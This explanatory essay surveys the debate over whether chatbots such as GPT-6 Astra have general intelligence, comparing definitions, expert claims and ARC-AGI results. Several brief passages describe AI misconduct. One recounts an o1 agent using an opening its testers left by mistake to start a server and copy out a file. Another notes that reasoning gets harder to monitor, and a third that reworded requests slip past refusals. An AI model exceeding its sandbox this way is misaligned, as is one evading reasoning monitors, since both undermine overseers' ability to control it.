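# Whether chatbots such as ChatGPT have general intelligence, and how well their abilities are known

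## The argument and the background it needs

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The most familiar is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use the same program to draft contracts, write software, ask about symptoms and work through mathematics, and this range has led to a dispute over what kind of ability these systems have. Some researchers and executives hold that they already have general intelligence, which in its plainest sense means competence across many kinds of task. Others regard them as capable but narrow. They hold that developers know from testing what their products can and cannot do, even though nobody can explain why a chatbot gives a particular answer, and that there is no good reason to expect superintelligence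 (a system far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) within the next few years.

How well developers can know a product depends partly on how much of it they designed, and they design less of a chatbot than one might expect.

### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. The network takes in text as lists of numbers and transforms them through layers of arithmetic, whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. The last layer gives a probability for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The weights start out random, so the early predictions are useless.

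Pretraining improves the probabilities that a network gives to possible next words. A training program takes a passage that someone wrote, hides what comes next, compares the network's probabilities with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the passage "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good network gives "deserved" a high probability as the next word and "grapes" a very low one. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it, so the penalty is 0.69 for a word at probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a word at 0.01. Developers call the average penalty the pretraining loss, and the training program does nothing except lower it. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a podcast of November 2025, the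 computer scientist Cal Newport roughly estimates that the program may repeat this step hundreds of billions or even trillions of times.

The developers choose the text, the objective and the size of the network. Mitchell gives about 175 billion weights for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its later models. It released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman disclosed little about the model except that it was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic.

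Chatbots develop their abilities during training, without programmers writing them in. Newport gives the example of addition. The training text contains many sums, and a network that has to predict what follows "two plus three equals" will do better if some part of it can add, so such a part may form. Developers can influence the result by including more mathematics or program code in the training text, but they only find out afterwards what the network can do. Newport, who doesn't believe in superintelligence, describes them as leaving the machine to run for six or seven months and then coming back to ask, "what can it do?"

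A network that has only been pretrained just continues text. GPT-3 wrote good English but also produced bizarre and dark passages, since its training text held plenty of both. *Post-training* turns such a network into something people can use. Developers assemble sample requests with good and bad answers and adjust the weights to favour the good ones. They also pay workers to pick the best of several responses, and train the model on those preferences. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend) as what went into that model. Brockman told an interviewer, as R&D World reports, that a better pretrained model speeds up all later training because it makes fewer mistakes when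 it tries things out.

The developers choose the examples and rewards for this kind of tuning, but not how far the model generalizes from them. Newport guesses that it uses a couple of hundred thousand examples, far fewer than pretraining, and the model has to extend them to every request it receives. It will refuse a plain question about building a bomb, but he thinks someone who words the question differently enough from the examples can often still get an answer.

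Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so the system can use more computation on hard problems than on easy ones and correct false starts. Developers decide which final answers to reward and how much text to allow, while training produces the methods that appear in the steps. The steps do not always show the methods a model uses. According to Android Authority, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that monitoring gets harder as models solve harder tasks with less written reasoning, or sometimes none.

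The last ingredient is ordinary software, a control program that people write line by line. A language model on its own takes in text and puts out one word. The control program calls the model repeatedly, adds each new word to the text and sends the finished answer to the screen. It can also let the model's output trigger actions, such as searching the web, running code or clicking a mouse. Engineers call such a system an agent. The model's weights stay fixed during use, so it has no lasting memory, and developers work around this by having it write notes and read them back later. Brockman told Stratechery that this simple technique goes "unreasonably far".

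One incident shows how the pieces combine. Testers asked o1 to break into a server and fetch a hidden file, but they had forgotten to switch the server on. The agent scanned the network, found another opening that the testers had left by mistake, and used it to start the server with a command that copied out the file. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI since the early 2000s, cites the incident as evidence that nobody controls these systems. Newport replies that the model was probably continuing text like the many online articles on what to do when a server is down. He may well be right about the mechanism, but the testers had neither built in the trick nor expected it, and learning afterwards where it came from would not have helped them list it beforehand among the things the agent could do.

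### The known-limits argument

The view that chatbots are capable, limited and well understood by their testers can serve as an argument against near-term superintelligence. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Chatbots are narrow. *This is false if one system performs well across many unrelated domains, including on tasks for which nobody prepared it.*
2. Developers know the abilities and limits of chatbots well from testing. *This is false if released models keep doing, or failing at, important things that the tests did not bring to light.*
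3. Superintelligence requires what chatbots lack. *This is false if a system could far outdo the best humans in nearly all intellectual work without it.*
4. The chatbots of the next few years will lack it too. *This is false if more training or a new method supplies it in that time.*

The conclusion is that superintelligence is not near. The full argument can be called the "known-limits argument". It is reconstructed from the work of several writers, and none of those discussed here defends all four premises.

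The premises are independent, though the first two are especially easy to confuse. A system can be narrow even if its abilities are poorly understood. Mitchell recounts a case from 2018 in which a neural network did nothing but sort pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant, with high accuracy. Pictures of malignant lesions often included a ruler, so the network leaned towards "malignant" whenever a ruler was present, and its makers did not notice this at first. A general system's abilities can also be well understood. An office program with middling skill at hundreds of unrelated jobs would be general, and if its measured error rate for each job held steady month after month, its buyers would know how well it did each one. Premises 3 and 4 are also independent of each other. If superintelligence requires lasting learning from experience and the models of 2028 have it, then the requirement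 is real but no longer an obstacle.

The rest of the argument relies on Premise 2. The other premises depend on something that chatbots lack, and a person who does not know chatbots' limits cannot say what that is. So doubts about how chatbots are tested weaken the argument even for someone who feels sure that chatbots are narrow.

Newport comes closest to making the complete argument. His essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, from the same week as the podcast, calls AI a technology like any other, of which "There are things it can do and things it can't". He says that people with engineering experience can study the latest developments and make reasonable predictions about the near future, and that nobody knows how to get from current systems to ones that could build cutting-edge computer systems on their own. This is roughly premise 2 plus the conclusion, though he attributes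 the knowledge to engineers in general and does not base it on the developers' tests. In the podcast he also says that we have "no idea" how language models arrive at their predictions and cannot foresee what they will produce. This is consistent with his essay, because one can be unable to predict a single output and still know the range within which outputs fall, as an insurer does with accidents. But it still has to be shown that chatbots are like this, and his main evidence, that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, concerned the models of 2025.

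He is more explicit about the remaining premises. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September 2026, he says that superintelligent machines, if they are possible at all, are "many, many key technical innovations away" and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough, which amounts to premises 3 and 4. He had begun making this case in a 2025 essay, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, where he attributed the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to bigger networks and more text, and asked whether AI was already about as good as it would be for a while. He does not say in these pieces that chatbots are narrow, and in the podcast he says they reason fairly well.

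Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, holds something like premise 1. According to R&D World, he thinks language models often struggle with tasks unlike those in their training. He also holds a version of premise 3, about human-level intelligence rather than superintelligence. He argues that predicting sequences is only one of the things a mind does, so a system built on it alone will lack the rest. Mitchell shares many of his doubts about how well the models generalise, but she disagrees with premise 2, calling the current methods of testing them "deeply flawed". Brockman, by contrast, told Big Technology in April 2026 that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that they would reach human-level general intelligence.

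The premises also do not fully support the conclusion, because the argument covers only chatbots and their successors. A commenter under Newport's 2025 essay, who works on the safety of superintelligence and agrees that language models will not lead to it, objected that researchers would then look for another kind of AI that might.

### The claims of September 2026

The present round of the dispute began on 3 September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, though definitions vary a good deal. His other remarks were more guarded. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Android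 Authority reports that he added "For me personally, I do think we're there" but declined to declare it on OpenAI's behalf. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. Before the announcement, he had told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Five months earlier he had described himself as "70 to 80% there".

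Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, was less guarded. He wrote on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." The rest of the post, given in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*, is a line about four years of progress and a congratulation. He had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved, but Fridman had offered him what Fortune (2026) calls a very unusual measure, whether an AI could build a technology business worth a billion dollars. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports his post alongside a call for extreme caution that Pachocki issued the same day.

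On 10 September the AGI Society, a research body with its own journal and conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the two statements with the evidence. The paper finds that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and adds that no generally accepted test exists. It then goes through the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and finds that some of the abilities they cover have not been directly evaluated on Astra. Days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof of a famous problem in mathematics, but the paper points out that a stronger, unreleased model generated it, and that what several systems can do between them does not show that Astra can do it all.

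Other researchers had already responded. Marcus, in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and judged that Astra met one or two of his own ten criteria. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was very confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh was sceptical that Astra is general, but his prediction does not support the known-limits argument, because he could not yet name the failures he expected. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in the same article that without a stable definition of AGI, no score on a particular test could establish that a system had crossed into a new category.

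Some experts thought the announcement went too far, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it came years late. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language", because predicting text turned out to require so much knowledge of the world that people could ask the resulting models almost anything. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, one of the early advocates of AGI research, had been using Astra when Musser spoke to him. He said it did only what he could have done himself, but faster, and he did not think it qualified as AGI.

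## What counts as general and what counts as narrow

Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel know much the same machines but reach opposite conclusions about whether they have general intelligence, so at least part of their disagreement must be about what "general" means. Four definitions of general intelligence differ clearly on what qualifies. Applying them to the same six cases shows where they differ: a pocket calculator; Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein; a person who is gifted in one field and untrained in most others; the ChatGPT of 2022; and a frontier chatbot of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

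### Reward in every possible environment

The most exact of the four comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They wanted a measure that would work for any machine, whatever its senses and inner workings, so they could not use humans as the standard. They started from a plain-language definition of intelligence, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically.

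An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. The environment is whatever sends the observations and rewards. In one of their examples a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased will switch. Nearly any game, puzzle or test can take this form. The agent's score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

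Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

π stands for the agent and μ for one environment. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity, but printing a long random string takes a program about as long as the string itself. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits about one in a million.

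Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point to the common intelligence-test question of what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

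Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Its V for chess is high, but chess takes many bits to describe and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward anywhere else. As an invented example, suppose chess took 25 bits and a trivial pattern game took 5. A perfect chess machine would score 1/33,554,432 from chess. A crude learner that got half the available reward in the pattern game and none in chess would score 1/64, about half a million times as much. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

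Like Deep Blue, AlphaFold and the calculator count as narrow. People are harder to classify. They can spot and exploit the structure of very simple environments, but much of the human brain is built for the human senses. Legg and Hutter leave open whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

Although precise, the definition only partly settles how general chatbots are. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward". K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, usually small, but ten bits are enough to change an environment's weight a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)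 supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Still, the ChatGPT of 2022 could pick up a simple pattern from a few examples in a conversation, which Deep Blue could not, so ChatGPT ranks higher. The models of 2026 presumably rank higher again. How close any of them comes to a person is unknown. The formula also makes generality a matter of degree, with no score at which a system becomes general.

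### Depth and breadth as separate scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, compares nine earlier definitions. All of them stressed generality, but some left out how well the system had to perform. The group therefore rates depth and breadth separately. Depth runs from level 0 (no AI) through "emerging" (level 1, equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), "competent" (level 2, at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (level 3, the 90th percentile) and "exceptional" (level 4, the 99th) to "superhuman" (level 5, better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system must reach a level on most tasks to be rated at that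 level, and it may perform better on some.

Their table covers four of the six cases. It lists a calculator as narrow at level 0, Deep Blue as narrow at level 4, and AlphaFold as narrow at level 5, because AlphaFold does one thing better than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT is in the general column at level 1, "Emerging AGI", along with Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. That rating dates from September 2023. The table also lists the best language models of the time as level 2 *narrow* systems for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

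Later accounts have muddled this scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the level 1 model as "ChatGPT4.5", though no model matching that name existed when Morris and colleagues wrote. They also describe the levels of performance as levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the scheme as having five grades of generality in one passage and two in another.

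Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reasonably object to treating breadth as a yes-or-no matter, which would put a system that handled forty unrelated jobs in the same column as one that handled four thousand. They propose five grades of breadth instead. A bigger gap is that Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master and whether any are compulsory, and they offer no benchmark. They think it is easy to show that a system falls short, by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Passing would always be provisional, and testers would have to keep adding new tasks. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still describes a lack of empirical grounding. It proposes testing against a taxonomy of human cognition, much as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a profile of human abilities in 2025.

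The scheme gives an odd result when applied to people. Morris and colleagues assume that individual humans are generally intelligent despite their uneven performance. But they define the percentiles for each task relative to adults who already have the relevant skill. A brilliant mathematician who never learned law, accountancy or Finnish would fall below the median in each of those, and on most tasks if the list is long enough. Strictly applied, the scheme would then rate her a level 1 general intelligence, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023.

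Whether the chatbots of late 2026 have reached level 2 depends on the missing list and on how much weight learning is given. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He also said that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune.

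### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues, who quote this definition, like that it is based on results rather than inner workings. They object that some abilities we connect with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. The definition also seems to require that companies actually use the system, but the law or public opinion might prevent them from using one that could do the work. If "work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, no chatbot can qualify. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that it did not have physical jobs in mind.

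The calculator, Deep Blue, AlphaFold and the ChatGPT of 2022 all fail to meet this definition. So does the gifted mathematician, because no single person outperforms other people at most jobs. Since no human meets it, the definition cannot describe the kind of intelligence humans have. It marks the point at which machines could take over most paid work, which is a sensible goal for a company but not a measure of that kind of intelligence. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials for Astra.

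Definitions of AGI fall at different levels. Morris and colleagues place the one in OpenAI's charter at about level 4 in the general column. Legg's later use of the term, for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is at about level 2. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig held in 2023 that breadth alone is enough, which corresponds to level 1. So Agüera y Arcas can say that AGI arrived years ago, and someone using the charter's definition can say it has not arrived yet, even if they agree about what each machine can do.

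### People as the anchor

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, defines general intelligence as having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It uses clear cases, above all people, to set how much is enough. Breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. The comment's examples of systems without breadth are calculators and chess programs. Depth means strong performance in those domains, beyond "superficial engagement". Salvaggio (2026) quotes this definition and then attacks it in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*.

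The mathematician passes easily, since she can also hold a conversation, plan a journey and follow a film. The ChatGPT of 2022 had broad enough abilities, but it is debatable whether they were deep enough. Chen and colleagues judge that the frontier models of early 2026 pass, and by the same reasoning their successors do too.

The table compares the verdicts. Legg and Hutter rated Deep Blue themselves, and Morris and colleagues rated the first three machines in the table and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The *Nature* comment described calculators and chess programs as narrow and the frontier models as general. The remaining entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

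| Case | Legg and Hutter | Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's charter | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Close to nothing | Narrow, level 0 | Not AGI | Narrow |
| Deep Blue | Very low | Narrow, level 4 | Not AGI | Narrow |
| AlphaFold | Very low | Narrow, level 5 | Not AGI | Narrow |
| Person gifted in one field only | Unknown, far above Deep Blue | General, perhaps only level 1 | Fails the standard | General |
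| ChatGPT of 2022 | Unknown, above Deep Blue | General, level 1 | Not AGI | Broad, depth doubtful |
| Frontier chatbot of late 2026 | Unknown, presumably higher | General, level 1 or 2 | Not shown | General |

None of the four definitions puts a chatbot of late 2026 in the same category as Deep Blue. The first premise of the known-limits argument, that chatbots are narrow, is therefore wrong if "narrow" means what it meant for chess machines. Someone defending the premise would have to use "narrow" to mean that chatbots perform shallowly or unreliably, or that they fail on tasks they weren't prepared for. Critics of the *Nature* comment argue roughly this.

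### The exchange in *Nature*

In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues conclude that, "by reasonable standards", artificial systems with general intelligence already exist. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus contest nearly every step of the reasoning in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a short reply they published in the same journal.

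The argument is that people are the model cases of general intelligence and are neither perfect nor superintelligent, so a machine need not be either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that this definition drops the part that mattered. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that success on a fixed set of tests was never enough. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the widely accepted formal version, and blame the change in meaning partly on commercial incentives.

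Historically, definitions have differed in how much they emphasize learning. Morris and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. That standard is demanding, but it is mostly about usefulness. Later writers, such as Murray Shanahan in 2015, put more emphasis on learning, and some still do. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire competence in any domain, which combines Legg and Hutter's breadth with François Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiently. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a narrower objection, that the comment moves from "general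 intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they were the same. They differ because OpenAI's definition of the second demands something that no person has.

Nobody has a decisive test for general intelligence in people, so we infer it from what they do. In their comment, Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, about the level of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversing with them. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve.

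Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the rule because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In a 2025 study, language models and people rated the reliability of news outlets. Their final ratings often agreed, but when outlets were controversial and evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models classified the outlets confidently even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

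The pigeon case is a weaker objection than it seems, because it shows that success at one task is weak evidence of ability at others, and the comment relies on success at many. The news study is a stronger objection, but it also revealed the models' weakness through their behaviour, since they were confident when the evidence was poor. A better behavioural test would have detected this. The appeal to mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to history. Legg and Hutter's definition places no limits on an agent's inner workings, so people who also require the right kind of internal process cannot use it as the original standard.

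The last step is the claim that frontier models already meet the lower two tiers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distrust the test scores behind it. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported to have passed the Turing test, relied on conversational tricks and credulous judges, and developers now train models on benchmark questions or on artificial data that closely resemble them. They also cite recent medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests the models were not using those inputs, and became unstable when the cases changed slightly. They add economic evidence, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. The economic evidence is weak. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, two of the workplace studies they cite date from 2023 and cover the models of that time, and a firm can fail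 to profit from a capable system for many reasons. The medical results are stronger evidence because they concern what the models did.

Chen and colleagues would accept strong results in several unrelated domains, at a level that would satisfy us in a person, as evidence of general intelligence. If a model failed badly in a whole domain where ordinary adults cope, that would presumably count against their view. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would look for performance that holds up when the task is new, the goal shifts or information is missing, and for a system that withholds judgement when it should. A model that wins an olympiad medal but misreads a slightly altered scan can pass the first test and fail the second. The first premise of the known-limits argument depends partly on tasks nobody prepared the system for, so the critics' test is more relevant to it, even if one rejects their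 demand for the right mechanism.

### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Salvaggio objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He traces the *Nature* comment to functionalism, the theory that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that Turing could propose such a test in 1950 because nobody was then building machines to pass it. Developers now optimise language models to produce text that resembles human text, so he considers it circular to treat that resemblance as evidence of a mind. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knew the law, and he doubts even that, since legal practice involves caring whether a statement is true.

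The circularity matters a good deal for consolation or conversation, where most of what a test can detect is whether the text sounds right. It matters less for tasks whose results can be checked outside the text. Salvaggio grants this for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward success at tasks, so they no longer train only for resemblance. Even if one accepts Salvaggio's objection in full, it concerns whether to call the machine intelligent. The known-limits argument requires chatbots to be narrow in what they do, and he insists that they do plenty.

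### One word with several meanings

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the answer depends on what one means by general intelligence. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that you could call it that if you like. The term might mean that machines have whatever combination of abilities let humans build a civilisation. It might mean only that people now argue seriously over whether humans or machines are smarter, which they did not ten years earlier, or that machines are so plainly superior that the arguing has stopped. In the summer of 2025 they guessed that GPT-5 reasoned less generally than a human child and made up for it with a vast store of memorised shallow patterns. Much stronger models have appeared since. They also said that nobody knew whether closing the gap would take a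 little more scale, one new idea or four. They mostly avoid the term AGI and speak of superhuman AI, because they think the comparison with humans matters more.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose evaluating models for generality rather than intelligence. Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, they argue, and scores on puzzles meant to measure it are a poor guide to which models people find useful. One can measure generality without assuming that a hidden quality produces it, most simply as a model's expected score over a whole population of tasks. In their example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but finds that no single quality fits the conflicting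 demands of the three games. The third trains the robot for good results across all three games and does best.

Dhar and colleagues point out, though, that two models can have the same average score when one fails only on hard tasks and the other on trivial ones. They therefore plot how a model's success rate falls as tasks get harder, calculate how widely its successes spread along the scale of difficulty, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. A model gets a high value if it does nearly every task up to some difficulty and few beyond it, and a low value if its successes are scattered. This number can mislead on its own. By their formula, a system that solved every task up to difficulty 10 and none above would have a generality of about 0.11, while one that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and none above would have about 3.5, although the first can do everything the second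 can and much more. The measure therefore needs a separate figure for ability, as in the two scales of Morris and colleagues, and an agreed population of tasks, which does not exist.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued that human intelligence is not general either. He said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, the phrase really refers to human intelligence, which is specialised. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. He had made the same point in a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he said he preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence".

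Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no finite system can be the best at everything, and that any practical learner has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it meets. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

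LeCun and Hassabis each have a point, but neither point settles how general a chatbot is. LeCun's example shows that people are not universal, as Legg and Hutter had already suspected, but people play mediocre chess and also build aircraft, so they are hardly specialised in the way Deep Blue was. Hassabis's definition relies on the words "given enough". A laptop can also carry out any computation given enough time and memory, but we can infer little from that about what it will ever learn. Hassabis himself credited AI models in December with the same kind of theoretical generality as the brain, but a month later he told an audience in Davos that they were nowhere near human-level AGI.

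LeCun has since co-written a proposal based on his view, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). It argues that a machine able to do everything a human can would still not be truly general, and that developers should aim for specialised systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. If that is right, a narrow system could still have superhuman ability, and the third premise of the known-limits argument must identify something other than generality that chatbots lack. LeCun's candidate is the ability to cope with the complications of the real world. He thinks models built on text lack this ability, and he could hold that view however many subjects a chatbot had mastered. It is his reason for calling predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional".

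## Whether chatbots can solve kinds of problem they have not met before

A chatbot may handle many subjects only because its training covered them. Since 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet has been building tests meant to rule out this explanation.

### Why a high score can mislead

Chollet's argument, as Krakauer (2026) summarises it in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, starts from the idea that benchmark scores measure skill, and that enough training data will produce skill at a task without any general capacity to reason. For example, a company that wants good exam results can train its model on every past paper and on thousands of invented questions in the same style. The model's marks will go up, but they will be little guide to how it would do in a new kind of exam.

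In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure for a system that reaches a given standard at a task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has practised. Prior knowledge is what the system had before it began, and experience is what it took in while learning. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. A skill test puts them level. On Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, provided both started out knowing equally little about cards. Legg and Hutter's formula credits an agent with the reward it collects, however much its makers built in beforehand,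 while Chollet's marks it down for that help.

Nobody can work out how much relevant knowledge and experience a chatbot trained on much of the internet already has for a given task. Chollet's tests avoid this problem by using tasks on which stored knowledge should not help.

### Three versions of one test

The tests are called ARC-AGI, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs them. A task in the first version has a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 cells by 30. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic ideas about objects and geometry, so neither language nor schooling helps. Each task has its own rule and takes people about 30 seconds.

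Most AI approaches scored below 20 per cent on these puzzles for five years, even though language models grew enormously in that time, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The foundation's paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that models which answer without intermediate reasoning still do badly on these puzzles. OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason in steps, scored 87.5 per cent in late 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether this score showed intelligence in o3 or a weakness in the test.

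The second version, released in March 2025, keeps the grids, but its tasks require longer chains of reasoning or use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out from the task itself. In one task, a key shows coloured shapes with different numbers of holes. The other shapes in the grid have no distinguishing colour, and the solver must give each the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes, without being told that holes matter. People take about five minutes on an average task. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0 per cent. In July 2026 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.5 per cent, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

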